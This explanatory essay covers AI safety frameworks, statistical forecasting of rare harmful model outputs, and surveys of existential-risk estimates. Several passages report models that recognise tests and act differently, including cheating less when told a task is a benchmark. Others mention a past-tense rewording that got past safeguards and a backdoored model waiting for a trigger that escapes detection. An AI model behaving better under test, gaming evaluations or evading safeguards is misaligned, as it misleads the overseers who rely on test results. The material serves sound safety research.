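At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. A framework resembles a risk register because it lists dangers and describes what the company will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for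 Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The frameworks had large gaps as risk registers. Most covered only two to four types of risk, usually chosen from cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. No company published probability or severity scores for its risks, and only Microsoft clearly assigned risk owners.

The frameworks also scored very badly on finding hazards missing from their lists. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers without working from a fixed list, and all twelve companies scored between 0 and 10%. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that their testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve described a process designed to find new kinds of danger.

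The results were slightly better for monitoring after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50% for having some process to identify new risks, while nine companies scored 10% or less. Meta also scored 75% for its plans to add new risks to its assessments and design tests for them. However, that process started only once a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so it could miss a model that made an attack much easier without completing it alone.

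Some companies' rules for choosing risks also make uncertain ones less likely to be listed. OpenAI and Meta required a risk to be measurable, among other conditions. Cohere left out the danger of AI acting autonomously or copying itself, saying that research into its likelihood was immature. Poor understanding is no reason to leave a danger off a register, since recording known unknowns is one of a register's main purposes. A company can list such a danger even if it has good reasons not to build an elaborate test for it.

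These scores measure what companies promised in their frameworks, which may differ from what they did. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, for example, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for research that a company had not written into its framework. A company could also score well for a process that was badly designed or never carried out. The scoring involved judgement, and SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write its framework. Some frameworks have since changed, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026. Even so, the near-zero scores for finding new risks are unlikely to be an accident of scoring, because all twelve companies received them.

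Legal penalties may not close the gap. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less, so the law could encourage vague frameworks unless it also sets out what they must contain.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, specifies the contents in more detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other serious risks, using evidence that includes incidents and near misses with their own and similar models. Some of their tests must be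 open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour.

A regulator can check that a developer carried out this search, but it can't directly see what the search missed. It could compare the developer's list with one that an outside team drew up separately, although both teams might have copied the same four headings from the Code.

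## Predicting rare AI failures from tests

After listing a danger, a developer has to find out how often its model would cause it. Developers usually test a model on thousands of inputs, but people may then use it billions of times. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in 10,000 tests is about 1%, yet a billion uses would produce about a thousand of them. If all 10,000 tests are clean, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

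Asking each test question only once also misses many possible failures, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and may answer differently next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

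### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures in a much larger deployment from the elicitation probability of each test query. This is the probability, p, that the model's answer to the query shows the bad behaviour. A query with a p of 1 in 10,000 and one with a p of 1 in 10 billion would both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is a million times more likely to fail.

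The next step is to turn each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities. Jones and colleagues then apply extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), shrinks exponentially as ψ rises:

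ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit this line to the ten highest test scores. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that one query in n exceeds, by setting S(ψ) to 1/n, and convert it back to a probability:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

On this line, each tenfold increase in n divides the logarithm of p by the same number. In the following invented example, each tenfold increase halves the exponent.

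| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 million | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly produce no failures. But among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one to which the model gives a harmful answer about 10% of the times it is asked.

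In the main experiment, an AI wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would answer with one particular harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, so they didn't need to generate any answers. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets of queries. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the test scores.

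| Quantity forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the tail method's forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been very far off. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake because it could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

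A model can give the same instructions in many ways, so checking for one particular sentence misses the others. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a key word from the instructions. They correctly forecast whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

They also gave a model 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that adapt it to a job) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by only 0.06 orders of magnitude on average. However, how a model chooses between two written options may differ from how it acts in a long task.

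### Sampling from a more dangerous distribution

The tail method needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring one by repeated sampling can take thousands of answers. Importance sampling reduces the work. The tester draws samples from an altered distribution, q, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the alteration by weighting each failure by its probability under the original distribution, p, divided by its probability under q. The failure probability is then

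P(failure) = average over samples from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x),

where F(x) is 1 if sample x is a failure and 0 if it is not.

Suppose the alteration makes every failure 10,000 times more likely, so that a one-in-a-million failure happens once in 100 samples. A thousand samples would contain about ten failures. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so together they count as 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 samples gives an estimate of one in a million. Plain sampling would need about ten million samples to find ten failures.

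In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often random text would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They used three tiny language models and picked tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities with more than four billion random inputs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling.

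Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate if the search misses some of the ways a failure can happen. If a failure has two equally likely causes and the altered distribution produces only one, the tester will see many failures but report half the true probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. If the altered distribution produces the neglected failures only very rarely, a single one may receive an enormous weight and badly distort the estimate.

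Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that the search often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs, so the estimate was zero. Extrapolating from internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that a method that overestimates may suit an audit for catastrophic risks, where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

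Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers from ordinary open models. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, then reweighted its answers. This matched plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals and relies on another AI to judge which answers are harmful, so errors in those judgements also affect the estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the unaltered model and keep shifting effort towards half-finished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

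### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on real user messages marked as toxic. For all eleven models, the method underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They proposed changing the model so that the same simple method would work better.

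During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small group representing testing and a large group representing deployment. They made a forecast from the small group, measured its error on the large one, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. Such adjustments can make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one run without protection against this, the forecast improved but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks adjustments that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score.

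In the main language-model experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the new method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error about eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts cut it by a factor of less than 6, though it reduced the worst leaks about as much. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training cut it by a factor of 15.

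A version designed to change the model as little as possible improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of toxic messages. Schwarzer and Niekum tested language models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. When they checked 8,064 longer replies for this, they found 388 leaks from the original model and none from the trained one.

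### Where the forecasts break down

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same source. But real users find new purposes for a model, and attackers change their wording until something works. Angell and colleagues had an AI reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A developer can add such rewordings to the test, but can't add a kind of request that nobody has thought of. If that kind makes up 1 in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including it, while a million real queries will include about ten such requests. A Good–Turing estimate might show the developer that the test is missing some kinds of request, but it can't show how dangerous they are.

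The forecast also depends on the tail keeping its shape. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the line is straight only for some distributions. If the true curve bends upwards beyond the test data, the forecast will be too low, and a bend is hard to detect from only ten points. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. They expect the method to work over larger gaps, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses requires extrapolating by a factor of a million.

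Forecasts of the total number of failures usually treat uses as independent. If each of a billion uses has its own one-in-a-million chance of failing, the total will be close to 1,000. But suppose failures depend on a shared condition, such as a faulty update, that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising and would make 1 use in 1,000 fail. The average failure rate is still one in a million, but there is now a 99.9% chance of no failures and a 0.1% chance of about a million. Tests run before the condition arises will find no failures. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault could affect all of them at once. Separately developed models may also share weaknesses.

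### Models that recognise a test

All these methods also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to distinguish records of test sessions from records of real use. The researchers measured the probability that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models reached 76 to 89%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

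A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls tentative, on two Anthropic models given a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

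In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the other direction, with all six models they studied behaving less safely in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false description made its results worse. Some models apparently did badly because they had guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

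Bayes' theorem shows how much weaker the evidence from passed tests can be when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model either never cheats or cheats on 34% of real tasks. If the cheating model cheats as often in tests, it has a 1.6% chance of passing ten independent tests. Ten passes then divide the odds that the model cheats by 64, which lowers a 50% prior probability to 1.5%. If the cheating model instead recognises the tests and cheats on only 7% of them, it has a 48% chance of passing all ten. Ten passes then divide the odds by only about 2, which lowers the same prior to 33%.

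More tests would help in that example, but not if the model recognises the whole set of tests and always behaves well when it does. Let r be the probability that a dangerous model recognises them, and s the probability that it passes them all if it doesn't. If a safe model always passes, the likelihood ratio for a clean result, dangerous against safe, is

r + (1 − r)s.

Adding tests can bring s close to zero, but the ratio never falls below r. If r is 90%, even a million clean tests only lower a 10% prior to 9.1%. The tests are in effect perfectly correlated, like tests of software whose faulty oracle misses every error.

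Developers can look for signs that a model recognizes a test, but the absence of such signs is weak evidence that it doesn't. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses evidence that knowledge of evaluations picked up in training can make a model behave more safely in them even if it never mentions being in a test. Anthropic therefore also examines models' internal activity. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers need that estimate to work out the likelihood ratio. *Evaluation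 Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on another leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

More realistic tests should lower r, but they are hard to make. One method takes real conversations and has the model under test rewrite the last few replies. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected how test-like the conversation seemed, even after nine rewritten messages.

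### The evaluation gap

Evaluation awareness is only one reason why test results may not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues call the whole difference between results in tests and in real use the "evaluation gap", and conclude that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be.

Some tests don't measure what they are meant to measure. A model may find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score, or it may deliberately underperform. Even a sound test can miss harm that depends on how people use the model. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Testers also can't foresee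 every way a model might fail. For example, researchers have got past safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Data from real use can narrow this gap. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability after release, so a developer can update its forecast and act before the failure appears. This helps with failures that society can survive while the developer learns about them.

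### Many small failures and one catastrophe

The methods in this section work best for failures that could happen many times, such as a chatbot giving instructions it should refuse to give. Each use is a new trial, and the developer can measure near misses and eventually compare its forecast with the number of failures that occurred. Such a forecast could replace a guess about one step in a larger risk model.

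An AI system's escape from human control might take thousands of actions over several weeks, most of them harmless on their own, and its success might depend on what access the system had and how people responded. No test query has an elicitation probability for that whole sequence, and there is no set of smaller escapes to which anyone could reliably fit a line. A forecast of a thousand bad answers in a billion uses therefore gives almost no information about the chance of a single escape.

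Wu and Hilton suggest a way to look for a model that behaves well in training but waits until deployment to cause a catastrophe. Testers would design a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model might meet in use, and then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. They would need a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could not meet it by accident, and a method of estimation that works without finding the trigger. Their example is a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random. If a dangerous model were waiting for a signal that was equally hard to find, importance sampling would probably return an estimate of zero.

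## Estimates of existential risk from AI and how they are obtained

Accident records and tests cannot give the probability that AI will destroy humanity, so almost every published figure is someone's judgement. Carlsmith built an estimate from six premises, but most people give a single number for the whole event. Researchers collect these numbers through tournaments, panels and mass surveys, and now also from AI models.

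### The main estimates

Three of the main sources come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) debated threats to humanity from June to October 2022. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers its ninth wave, from May and June 2026. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by large language models.

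AI researchers' best-known estimates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023.

Prominent individuals have also given estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. FRI quotes an estimate of 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

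The group figures in this table are medians.

| Date | Who | Event | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | Tournament AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2.13% |
| 2022 | Tournament AI experts | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
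| October 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| September 2026 | AIRO's AI models | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| 2025 | Dario Amodei | Extinction or a "catastrophic outcome" (reports differ) | Next few decades | 25% |
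| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI "could kill all humans" | Next decade | More than 10% |
| October 2026 | Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No fixed date | About 50% |

Many of these rows describe different events. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. It defined a lesser catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the population within five years. That would mean over 800 million deaths today, but civilisation might recover. The researchers' question included permanent disempowerment, which everyone could survive.

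Some surveys define "catastrophe" much more broadly. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, far above LEAP's 0.3% by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's estimates vary just as widely with the definition. Its experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 2% for the global catastrophe. Superforecasters gave the smaller event 70%, so their low figures for extinction don't come from a belief that AI is harmless.

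Statements by individuals are even less precise. FRI describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of extinction, while *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Scribner also lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that anyone giving such numbers was "really just making a wild guess". The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave no number but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, which one reader might take to mean 2% and another 30%.

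The time horizon of a risk estimate matters as much as the event it covers. A 10% risk over a decade would add up to about 54% by 2100 if the rate stayed constant. A forecaster who gave the same ten-year estimate but expected the danger to peak when AI first overtakes people would arrive at a lower total. Readers therefore can't convert a ten-year estimate into one for the century unless they know which pattern the forecaster has in mind.

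### Recruitment and incentives

FRI recruited experts for the tournament by contacting existential-risk organisations, university departments, laboratories and companies, and by advertising through blogs and Twitter. It recruited superforecasters through Good Judgment, a forecasting company. tastylive's *Fight Club* reports that 111 of the 169 participants finished every part. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously. The experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI is the median of only 29 answers.

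A normal forecasting tournament rewards accuracy once the outcomes are known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this works poorly for existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. A forecaster who correctly predicted extinction also could not be rewarded afterwards. For its long-range questions, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. If the others are thinking carefully, the best way to predict their answer should be to think carefully too. But a participant can also win by guessing the prevailing opinion, whether or not it is right. FRI offered bonuses to people who predicted others' views well and also wrote persuasive explanations.

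Grace and colleagues instead surveyed a large number of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered $50, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part. Each participant was randomly given one of three versions of the extinction question. The median probability was 5% for "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment, 10% for human inability to control AI causing it, and 5% for AI advances causing it within 100 years. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet its median was twice as high. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%, but the result still suggests that the answers are rough.

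Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarm, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. AI Impacts answers that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so worried enthusiasts can't account for the figure. This is a good reply to the charge of biased recruitment, but it also means that the median was no different among respondents who had thought more about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety.

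AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but had not published the results when it wrote its FAQ. Other large surveys have asked different questions. In a University College London poll of more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, about 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most did not mention extinction when asked an open question about their worries. These answers are consistent with a 5% median, since a researcher can give extinction that probability, mention misinformation first, and still expect AI to do more good than harm. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a more recent survey, in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development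 of the most advanced AI.

Survey estimates can depend more on who answers than on anything else in the method. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range among people arriving at a Harvard event on AI risk, who were asked almost the same question as in the researchers' survey. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who fear AI are more likely to attend such events or work on the problem. They may also know more about it, so their higher figures could reflect selection, knowledge or both.

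*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. LEAP follows its participants for three years, as FRI's *Introducing LEAP* explains, so changes in its results are less likely to come from a change in who is answering. For LEAP's early results, FRI asked the experts what share of the panel would eventually say that a given scenario best matched the state of AI, but its summary reported the average answer as the scenario's probability. These are different quantities, because if everyone expects 23% of the panel to choose a scenario, they may all be nearly certain that most of the panel will choose another. FRI corrected the summary after a reader objected.

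For AIRO, FRI takes the four highest-scoring models on a general index of AI capability, with at most one from each model family, and uses the median of their forecasts. In September 2026 the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Opus 5 was well below the other three, which must all have been at least 4.5% to produce that median. FRI can ask models hundreds of questions and repeat them whenever the news changes. But the models' training data include much human writing about AI risk, probably including earlier forecasts, so a model's agreement with human experts is not independent evidence that the experts are right.

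### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Suppose five people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. This table compares the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds for these estimates. The 1.6% headline figure in the 2022 essay on AI risk is a geometric mean of odds. The second and third rows show the results if one person changes their estimate.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
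|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 2.2% |
| The lowest becomes 0.0001% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| The highest becomes 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 3.4% |

The same five answers can therefore produce a headline estimate of 13%, 5% or 2%, depending on how they are combined. The mean depends heavily on the highest answer and barely changes whether the lowest is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both the highest and lowest answers. It also falls to zero if anyone answers 0%, so *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament, left the zeros out. The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which protects it from answers that are careless or given for effect but also discards any knowledge behind the extreme ones.

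Answers to the researchers' survey are skewed in the same way. The 1,321 people who answered its first version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. FRI and AI Impacts both report medians first, which is sensible for describing a typical respondent. But a government that trusted all the respondents equally would, like the insurer with 500 dams, need the mean, which is about three times the median.

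### Four months of argument

The tournament's participants could read one another's reasons and could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The gap between the two groups' estimates, in percentage points, was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war.

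Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, because disagreement from an equally well-informed person is evidence that you may be wrong. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more on long-range questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

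Other explanations for the disagreement reflect less badly on the participants. Both sides had probably met most of the arguments before, so hearing them again should not have changed their views much. On de Finetti's view of probability, they need not have agreed anyway. The format also made persuasion harder. Participants who commented on FRI's announcement recalled hurried notes, mostly anonymous teammates and replies that took more than a week. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

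FRI then tried a closer discussion between people concerned about AI and people sceptical of the danger. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the two groups began about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and again neither moved far. They looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. Resolving one of the best short-term cruxes would be expected to close the gap by about one point, or 5%. This suggests that evidence from the next few years may not settle the argument.

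### Percentages and "1 in X"

An experiment within the tournament's survey of the public casts doubt on what some of these numbers mean. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, FRI showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, then asked them to give their estimates as "1 in X". The examples ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and included being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000). The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

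The public's answers are therefore weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. People do not seem to have a settled estimate that a survey could record. When asked for a percentage, they may think of whole numbers from 1 to 99, while examples of very rare events pull them toward much smaller numbers. The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show that the lower figure is what people really believe. Putting the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1 in 15 million would require extraordinary confidence that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI will not cause it.

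An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the new format to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. This is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If the new format cut the tournament experts' 3% estimate by a factor of a thousand, the result would be about 1 in 33,000.

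One reason AI Impacts gives for trusting researchers' percentages is that someone who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to write a whole number should write 0 or 1, not 5. This argument is weak, because the college graduates' median was 5% in the percentage format and 1 in 15 million in the "1 in X" format. AI Impacts also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures than those who have not. If people who meant a tiny risk were writing 5% by mistake and reflection corrected this, the figures from those who had thought more should be lower. This is better evidence, although people who were already worried are also more likely to have thought about the subject. A direct test would randomly assign experts to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without the examples, to see whether the format or the examples change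 their answers.

### Slow and rapid AI progress

Two people can give different figures for AI risk because they expect different AI. LEAP tried to separate the two questions by asking for the risk on the assumption that progress up to 2030 is slow, and again on the assumption that it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the population were:

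| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert also attributed about 30% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow scenario and about 67% in the rapid one.

Suppose two experts both accept the bottom row. One thinks there is a 90% chance of rapid progress and a 10% chance of slow progress, which gives a risk of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%, or 9.2%. The other reverses the weights and gets 2.8%. Their estimates differ by more than a factor of three even though they agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be. LEAP collected its answers by June 2026, so the right-hand column is the most relevant for a reader who has since come to think slow progress is unlikely.

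Disagreement about capabilities can't fully explain why risk estimates differ. Anyone using these conditional figures would arrive at an overall risk between 2% and 10%, whatever progress they expected, so Irving's 50% must also rest on a much more pessimistic view of what very capable AI would do. In the tournament, the people most and least concerned about AI disagreed widely about extinction but agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. LEAP's participants likewise agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed 10% of the population.

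On the other hand, a scenario that ends in 2030 may understate how much depends on capabilities. AI that is only a good assistant in 2030 could surpass people in 2045, and the 2% for slow progress already includes that possibility. FRI's sceptics and concerned forecasters also disagreed much less about the next thousand years, giving median probabilities of 30% and 40% respectively that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. That outcome is broader than the existential catastrophe they had disagreed about, so the definition may explain part of the agreement. Still, the forecasts suggest that many of the sceptics see very harmful AI as a real but distant danger.

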